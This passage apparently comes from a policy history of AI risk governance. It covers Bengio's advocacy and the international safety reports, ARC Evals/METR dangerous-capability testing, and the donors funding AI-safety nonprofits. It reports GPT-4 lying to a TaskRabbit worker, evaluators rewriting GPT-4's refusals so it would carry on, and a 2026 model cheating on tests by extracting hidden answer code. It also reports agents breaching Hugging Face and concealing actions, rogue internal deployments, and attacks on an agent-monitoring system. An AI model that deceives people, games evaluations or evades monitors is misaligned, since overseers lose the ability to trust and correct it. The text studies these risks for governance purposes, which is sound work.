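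| Exceptionally capable future systems | Be ready to license development, halt it, limit the systems' autonomy, and require security strong enough to stop state hackers |

Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make "if-then commitments" that stated in advance which safety measures they would take if tests found a specified dangerous ability. They also asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not base that figure on any estimate of what the research would cost, and a company could have met it partly by relabelling existing work.

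The conditional design avoided the main weakness of the pause letter. FLI had asked companies to stop at a fixed level of capability, which gave anyone who thought GPT-4 harmless a reason to refuse. An if-then commitment requires agreement only on what to do if a particular danger appears, so sceptics who expect it never to appear give up little by accepting. Most of the burden would also not apply to small and predictable models.

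The paper came too late to have shaped the summit's agenda, and its ideas were not new. Anthropic had published a policy with an if-then structure in September. The paper added its authors' prestige to a package that specialists had been assembling for some time. *Science* published a later version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024, two days before ministers received the first findings of an international assessment that Bengio was by then leading.

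### Ditchley Park

Earlier in October, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had brought Western and Chinese scientists together at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao, also a Turing Award winner, is one of China's most eminent computer scientists. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Nineteen participants signed a statement. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, released it on 31 October, the day before the summit, as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

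The signatories said that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They recommended compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, including copies of open-source models, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted "red lines". Developers would have to convince regulators that a system would not cross them, and if it did, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The demand for a third of research spending appeared here too. The Chinese text is slightly firmer than the English, using "will" instead of "may" for the existential risk.

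The timing mattered because opponents of regulation often argued that Western restraint would let China overtake the West. The British government had invited China to the Bletchley summit and faced criticism at home for doing so. The statement showed that senior Chinese scientists, including the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, would publicly endorse the same fear and remedies as their Western counterparts, though it could not show what Beijing would do. Some of the Chinese signatories then attended the summit.

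Diplomats call such unofficial meetings "track II" talks. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), published on the same day as the statement, described them as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Fynn Heide was not a neutral judge, since he had signed the Ditchley statement and served as its press contact. Nobody at Ditchley could commit a government, and the organisers had invited people already concerned about safety. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but so did 27 other countries and the EU, and the declaration contained neither registration nor red lines. The scientists met again in Beijing and Venice, and Hinton also signed the statements from those meetings.

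### A divided field

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with his fellow prize-winners about the timing and nature of the danger. He argued that language models, trained mainly on text, had little understanding of the physical world and could not really plan, so human-level AI would need new methods. He also thought that the wish to dominate was a product of human evolution and did not come with intelligence. He expected engineers to choose the machines' objectives and build in limits, as they had learned to build safe jet engines. He has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." In the week before the summit, LeCun, whose employer had a commercial interest in open models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would suppress open AI research. He told FLI's president that Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists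 ammunition.

Both sides accepted that machines could in principle match human intelligence. They disagreed most about whether engineers could reliably give a very capable system the objectives they intended. LeCun expected ordinary engineering to solve this as the technology developed, while Bengio thought it was an open scientific problem that companies might not solve in time.

They also disagreed about what to do while the answer was unknown. Bengio recalled a 1939 dispute between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio concluded that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers have to act before the proof arrives. He also suggested that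 AI researchers resisted the warning because it was painful to doubt the value of their life's work. That may be true of some, but as he admitted, bias can affect either side, so this explanation does not help decide who is right.

Later evidence has favoured Bengio on objectives. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, examined the case that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It also found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident counts against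 the view that engineers simply choose a system's objectives, but it does not settle how likely extinction is.

Surveys placed most researchers between the two camps. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. A larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, produced the same median, and about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Most of the people invited did not reply to either survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Even so, a median of 5 percent suggests that the field neither dismissed the danger nor expected disaster.

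In a much smaller survey that Severin Field reported in 2025, 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's argument that control is useful for almost any goal. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

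Politicians did not try to decide who was right. Senators sometimes heard only one side. None of the three witnesses in July was a sceptic, though LeCun testified to a different Senate committee in September. After the summit, the UK's national academies asked for attention to both immediate effects and existential risk, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The governments at Bletchley treated the dispute as a gap in knowledge and asked for a scientific report. This suited them because they could take the warning seriously without accepting it or regulating anyone. Evidence may show what a model can do, but governments would still have to decide whether to put a small chance of catastrophe ahead of discrimination that is already happening.

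### The International AI Safety Report

On 2 November 2023 the British government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that it had commissioned Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. Choosing a participant in the dispute was a risk, but the report's structure limited his control. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated an expert, 26 senior advisers of varied views commented on the drafts, and the writers made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

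The interim edition of May 2024 reported a consensus that existing general-purpose AI could not escape human control. According to Karadeglija (2024), it added that experts disagreed about how plausible a loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) followed in January 2025 and covered topics including privacy, copyright and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control. Bengio and his team published two shorter updates later that year because the technology was changing too fast for an annual report.

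The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. It focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier and no longer treated bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as separate subjects, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. This narrower scope is closer to Bengio's own concerns, although the contributors included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers.

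According to the report, AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The report also said that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, so a test before release might miss a dangerous ability. Seven months later, the UN panel was examining the Hugging Face breach.

The most influential idea in the 2026 edition may be the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments may entrench a useless rule if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The UN panel made a similar point in its preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the repetition is better evidence of his influence than of independent agreement.

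The US was named on the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the next one, but declined to endorse the final text. Bengio confirmed the refusal, and the Commerce Department did not explain it.

### The chair as an advocate

The job restricted what Bengio could publish on behalf of governments, but it did little to stop him campaigning in his own name. In a June 2024 lecture, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, he set each "Report conclusion" beside a "Personal conclusion". He argued for the precautionary principle and international agreements on risk thresholds because the report had found that the timeline was uncertain. He also called for massive investment in AI that is safe by design, based on the report's finding that no current method could guarantee safety.

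Bengio is honest in separating his neutral assessments from his own policy demands, but an audience may not keep the two apart. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, with a statement from Bengio. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Apart from the insurance, he and his co-authors had asked for much the same in October 2023, though they had reserved licensing for exceptionally capable systems. Three years of writing neutral assessments had not softened his demands, and had probably helped him reach the Security Council.

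Bengio was already famous enough to be heard without the chairmanship. In November 2026, CBS News called him the most cited scientist alive in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. But citations measure standing among researchers, and the chairmanship also gave him working relationships with officials in more than 30 countries and a regular occasion to brief them, which Hinton did not have even with a Nobel Prize.

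Bengio's dual role as assessor and advocate also makes him easier to attack. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, shares the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with the UK's AI Security Institute. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the kind of safe-by-design AI he asks governments to support. A government that dislikes his proposals can cite these ties as a reason to distrust his assessments, even though dozens of other people write and review them.

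## ARC Evals and third-party testing: the proposal that was ready

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked governments to require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. A small nonprofit team, ARC Evals, had already tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March. The team was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but left in December 2023 and became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Of all the remedies discussed that year, governments most readily adopted third-party testing, in which someone other than the developer examines a model.

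### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Most tests of AI models consist of short questions with known answers. They reveal little about how dangerous a model is, because that depends on what it can do over many steps with real tools. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the alternative that ARC Evals developed.

The evaluators first choose a harm, and ARC Evals chose "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an AI system makes money, spends it on computing power, installs itself on new machines and changes its approach when something fails. A system that could do all this could multiply outside anyone's control, and its copies could carry out blackmail or ransomware attacks on a large scale. The researchers did not require the system to break out of its developer's servers, because a thief might steal the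 model.

They then break the harm into tasks they can set and mark. The study had twelve, from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a Harvard student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a login. All were easier than replication itself, so a system able to replicate in the real world should manage most or all of them, and one that fails most of them is probably not close to replicating. But a system could pass all twelve and still be unable to replicate.

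The next stage is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected it to a program that carried out its commands, returned the results and prompted it for the next command. A more elaborate version let the model browse the web and delegate work to copies of itself. When a model refused an unethical task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as a promise to plan the task and let the model continue. The researchers wanted to measure ability, because somebody with a stolen model could train away its reluctance. The overseers also intercepted messages to real people and played the part of the recipients.

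Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a threshold, and the developer or a regulator decides what to do. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded and three partly succeeded. In one attempt at the Harvard task, the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. The researchers concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate. If one had come close, somebody would have had to decide whether to restrict or withhold the model, and in early 2023 there was no agreed rule for making that decision based on test results.

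### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI published ARC's first results alongside GPT-4, in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks. ARC tested whether GPT-4, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating and acquiring resources.

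One episode still became famous. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone without that suggestion.

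The test had larger gaps than this. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks). OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but released GPT-4 anyway. When Kinniment and colleagues later compared versions using nearly the same software, the pre-release model completed one of the twelve tasks and the released model completed four. The released model could also work with longer texts, so the comparison is not exact, but ARC had evidently tested a weaker model than the public received.

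### From a pilot to a policy

The argument that governments should measure AI for themselves predates ChatGPT. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that states build their own teams to track the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They warned that governments would otherwise be taken by surprise and resort to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Most of their examples concerned present harms such as biased facial recognition, and they said governments should examine products already on sale without seeking privileged access to companies' work.

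Both were among the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which called for much more. The paper, published in May 2023, argued that developers could create dangerous abilities unintentionally, because models acquire skills in training that nobody predicted. It defined extreme risks as those on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Laws such as the draft EU AI Act concentrated on risky uses. But a model able to design weapons would be dangerous even in a harmless product, so somebody had to examine the model as well as its uses.

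The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the last of which is close to what ARC had tested. It separates these from a model's propensity to cause harm, which requires different tests. Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, either in the hands of a criminal or if the model itself pursued harmful goals, until there is strong evidence that safeguards work. They wanted the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors to evaluate models before, during and after training. They suggested that governments track the results, invest in outside testers, make audits compulsory for highly capable models and write the tests into law.

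Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked out the legal side in July. Seven of its 24 authors had also written the May paper. They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models separately: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. Governments would need a process for setting safety standards, a right to information from developers and some means of enforcement. The authors also proposed a scale that connected test results to release:

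| Result of the assessment | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | Releases the model without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Releases it under close monitoring, for example for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Releases it with strong safeguards, such as checks on users' identity |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | Withholds it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

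In September, companies began to write such rules for themselves. A responsible scaling policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer can handle with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until they improve. Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its policy into effect on 19 September. A week later ARC Evals, which had been advising several parties on the idea, published a general guide, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). The guide credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano of ARC, who also co-wrote the May paper.

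The guide lists five components: limits on capability, the protections needed at each level, a procedure for testing, a response if the model exceeds a limit, and some way for outsiders to check. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to keep users from getting that help and keep thieves from taking the model. It would not deploy the model, even internally, if it could not keep users from getting the help. If it could not protect the model from theft, it would stop developing models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

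The proposal also made an exception for a developer that believed reckless rivals posed an even greater danger. It could keep scaling if it had exhausted other options, such as pressing for regulation, and had told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

These dates support only part of the claim that the proposal was ready before ministers wanted it. The case for state measurement predated ChatGPT, and METR describes 2023 as its first full year, so its work had begun by 2022. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events in February 2023, including a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Those events took place after ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4's release and the pause letter. Their paper came out a month after the UK announced £100 million for its taskforce. Specialists therefore had a general argument and a working prototype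 when attention to AI risk grew, and they wrote the detailed policy while the policy window was open.

### Why testing survived and its rivals did not

For Kingdon, an idea survives only if it is feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who decide. Testing was feasible in that ARC had done it, though crudely. It was also cheap. The paper by Kinniment and colleagues had 13 authors, and even a much larger state team would cost little compared with a regulator for a whole industry. Testing required no statute, because a company could voluntarily give testers access, as OpenAI had.

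Companies could accept testing because it did not commit them to anything in advance. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had helped write the May paper, and OpenAI had already published an outsider's results without delaying a product because of them. Nobody was obliged to act on a bad result, which made the arrangement attractive to governments and companies but also made it weak.

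Like the if-then commitments that Bengio and his co-authors proposed, testing also suited people who disagreed about the danger. ARC Evals wrote that responsible scaling policies should appeal both to those who wanted a moratorium and to those who thought it was too early to worry. An official who dismissed the risk of extinction could still fund tests, expecting them to find nothing.

Licensing did worse on these conditions, although Anderljung and colleagues cited an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of respondents supported approval of some AI systems before release. Licensing needs legislation, a regulator with scarce expertise and a legal definition of the models it covers, and they admitted that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for that purpose. They also warned that regulation could strengthen the largest companies, and thought that licensing the models of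 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, so even the paper that made the best case for licences could give officials a reason to wait.

The proposed pause had failed mainly on acceptability. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 essay, argued that supporters of a pause lacked a coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal to stop under stated conditions. An international agency would have needed a treaty between rival states, and its inspectors could have done little until someone developed reliable tests.

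Testing had a further advantage over all three because each of them depended on it. A regulator cannot grant licences sensibly without knowing what a model can do, and a conditional pause needs a way to tell whether its condition has been met. People who wanted much stronger measures could therefore support testing as a first step. This fairly closely resembles what Frisch Aviram and colleagues call "salami tactics", dividing a large reform into harmless-looking slices, except that the advocates were open about the further measures they wanted.

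### The wording in official texts

Ideas and phrases from this small literature appeared in official documents within months:

| Official text | Wording or requirement | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments at the White House, July 2023 | Companies will consider whether models can "self-replicate" | ARC's test of GPT-4, described by OpenAI in March 2023 |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Covers models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023: "through means of deception and obfuscation" |
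| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier models "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones; developers should use safety testing and evaluations | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023: models "close to, or exceeding" the most capable |
| Progress report by the UK's AI Safety Institute, early 2024 | "pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities" | Shevlane and colleagues: evaluation for dangerous capabilities before deployment |
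| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must perform "model evaluation" | Shevlane and colleagues: write such evaluations into regulation |

The American order is the best evidence of borrowing. Its unusual phrase about deception differs from the paper's by one word. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, and the order's definition contains three of them in the same sequence: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading control. It leaves out the fourth, personalised disinformation. The overlap does not show who brought the text to the drafters, but they almost certainly had it or something derived from it.

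The other matches are weaker, because "evaluation" is an everyday word in machine learning and other people had defined the frontier in similar terms. By the autumn, ARC Evals and the British government may also have been influencing each other. ARC Evals' guide to scaling policies cites a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, so a minister was using the term before the guide came out.

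### What a test cannot establish

When an agent fails a task, the same model might still succeed with better software or more training. The difference between the early and released versions of GPT-4 suggests that such improvements matter. Kinniment and colleagues raised this objection to their own work. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the tested models to replicate, but said the results gave no good assurance about the next generation. They proposed testing repeatedly during training, using agents fine-tuned for the tasks, and studying how results change as models grow. These measures would make a reassuring result more trustworthy, but not conclusive.

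The problem gets worse if a model can recognise a test. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model might deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and Bengio's 2026 report found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. Developers can also weaken a test by training models to pass it, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests secret and examining the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but it helps less if a model knows what an evaluation usually looks like.

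Testing before release can also come too late. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and someone could steal it during that time. Anderljung and colleagues raised this in 2023 as a reason to regulate development as well as deployment. Pre-deployment testing was the most popular form of third-party testing, but by January 2025 METR, the organisation best known for the method, considered it an inadequate framework for managing the risk, according to its list of updates.

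Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. A company can decide which version of a model they see, for how long, and what they may publish. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Supporters can answer that limited access was better than none, and that voluntary testing gave both sides practice before any law required it. That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because voluntary testing only helps companies and testers prepare for a legal requirement if one eventually comes.

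The lack of standards was also obvious. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluations to be standardised, objective and strongly indicative of real danger, and said that current methods lacked many of these features. ARC Evals conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. Both thought the way to develop standards was to start testing and improve the methods, which is reasonable so long as nobody treats early results as proof of safety. Shevlane and colleagues listed such misplaced trust among the limitations of evaluation.

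Some of the people most worried about AI feared that governments would accept companies' scaling policies in place of regulation or an immediate pause. After such complaints, ARC Evals edited its guide on 26 October 2023 to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". The disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. Under a scaling policy, development continues until a test reveals danger, whereas supporters of a pause wanted development to stop until somebody had shown that it was safe. Anyone who doubts that tests can detect the danger in time has good reason to prefer a pause.

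### Third-party testing in 2026

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much access has improved. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a version without some of its usual restrictions, and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety practices and shared reports of internal incidents. When ARC tested GPT-4, it did not receive the final model and was not allowed to fine-tune the early versions.

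The measurement itself had become harder. METR now estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours, as Understanding AI reports. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

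| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. It also warned that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

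OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says that the review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also gained deeper access to AI companies in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that AI agents working within these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. This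 work goes well beyond the CAPTCHA test and addresses the objection that the danger may come before release.

Third-party testing is no longer cheap by nonprofit standards. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but each outside tester with deep access is another possible target for theft.

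Governments have been slower to build the capacity that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote that the EU AI Office had a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacked the capacity, and that nonprofits were filling in. One of them, FAR.AI, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence even though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The AI Office also pays METR for technical help.

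MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the launch in January of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. Its head, Miles Brundage, formerly worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the July 2023 paper. AVERI supported the Illinois bill that became SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits will check compliance with the law rather than test models for dangerous abilities, but the largest developers will no longer be able to choose whether to let an auditor in.

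## The nonprofits that advised governments, and who paid for them

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the pause letter, gave $1.4 million to ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4. According to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), FLI also gave $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that was advising officials in London. Many of the nonprofits working on AI risk that year had similar funding ties. They had separate staffs and sometimes disagreed about policy, but much of their money came from a few very rich donors.

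### Research and advice

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has worked on AI policy since 2016 and left Oxford University in 2021. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, nearly two-thirds of it on staff and contractors, and had 25 people by May 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*. It mainly produced policy proposals. Several of its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. The paper's wording on deception reappeared almost unchanged in the US executive order, and Bengio cited the paper in his Senate testimony.

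GovAI also wrote memos for British officials and seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had to carry out what ministers had announced. Secondees can affect details that published papers don't cover, but they leave few traces, so it is hard to say which decisions they changed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, founded in 2020, focused on advice. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, had proposed in 2021 that governments monitor AI themselves. Before the Bletchley summit, TIME reported that she spent much of her time advising UK officials on technical details. She wanted the summit to produce real accountability instead of "pinky promises from companies". She and Nikhil Mulani also proposed, on GovAI's website, a system for developers to share information about their models with the government.

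TIME's profile is good evidence that advisers had access to officials, but it does not show which advice officials took. It also suggests that some of these advisers cared about more than catastrophe. Whittlestone encouraged officials to consult AI ethics experts, and said she was "almost worrying" that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power.

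### Campaigns

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), founded in 2022, combined campaigning with technical research. It ran a computing cluster that about 200 researchers had used by November 2023. It was best known for the statement on extinction, but the Center for AI Safety (2023) also described itself as one of the main technical advisers to the UK taskforce on the summit's scientific programme. It was also advising the US State Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, a developer that the US government might regulate. A related body, the CAIS Action Fund, had revenue of $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.

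The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was older and richer, with about twenty staff. It spent $16.3 million in 2023, including $9.9 million on grants and only $2.2 million on policy research and advocacy. In September it sent the summit's organisers a draft declaration and recommended that governments meet again every six months. FLI later counted the summits planned for South Korea and France as a success for its recommendation. They are weak evidence of its influence, since hosts of a new summit often want another to follow, and the third summit took place nine months after the second, rather than six.

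ControlAI, which started in 2023, was purely a campaign group. FLI used its press contacts to help ControlAI and other partners place articles and get interviews. There is little evidence that ControlAI changed official decisions that year, and it was too new to have made anyone more receptive to its ideas.

### Staff for Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, formed in 2022, trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find temporary jobs in government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described placements of one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay the salaries of people in such placements.

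Horizon itself was small, with 11 employees and $4.2 million in expenses, according to its 2023 tax filing as summarised in Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The expenses included grants to other organisations, among them $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists for fellowships.

A Politico investigation, relayed in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), found that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had provided Horizon's first money, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a licensing agency, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

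The fellows' work is harder to document. Horizon's profile of one fellow, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described work "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour because it limits China's access to advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give US buyers priority for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many Republicans supported such controls for national security reasons, so Banks could have favoured them without a fellow's suggestion.

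A fellowship can have more influence after it ends than while it lasts. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that Horizon had placed every fellow, and that everyone who had finished a fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that Horizon was still recruiting in July 2026, with base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Few congressional offices could spend that much on a specialist in one subject.

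### Where the money came from

The most important donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members became "longtermists", who think that preventing threats to humanity's whole future should take priority over short-term causes. If huge numbers of people may live in the future, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction has great expected value. A donor who accepts this argument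 has a reason to fund work on AI risk years before politicians ask for it.

Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder. GovAI had also operated under the legal umbrella of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity, but planned to leave in 2024. Open Philanthropy (2024) then recommended another $2.5 million for GovAI, which expected Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years.

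CAIS depended on the same source for a time. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another $4.03 million in April 2023, shortly before CAIS published the statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy stopped supporting CAIS that October. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records a final $1.87 million, meant to cover about a year of operations.

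Horizon's accounts are harder to follow. It began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, nearly three times the revenue it reported that year. This is probably because US nonprofits usually record a multiyear grant when a donor promises it, and the payments can come later. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. About $14 million of that came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which manage money for other donors, whom the filings do not name.

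Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another large donor, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to many groups working on catastrophic risks. He also sat on FLI's board.

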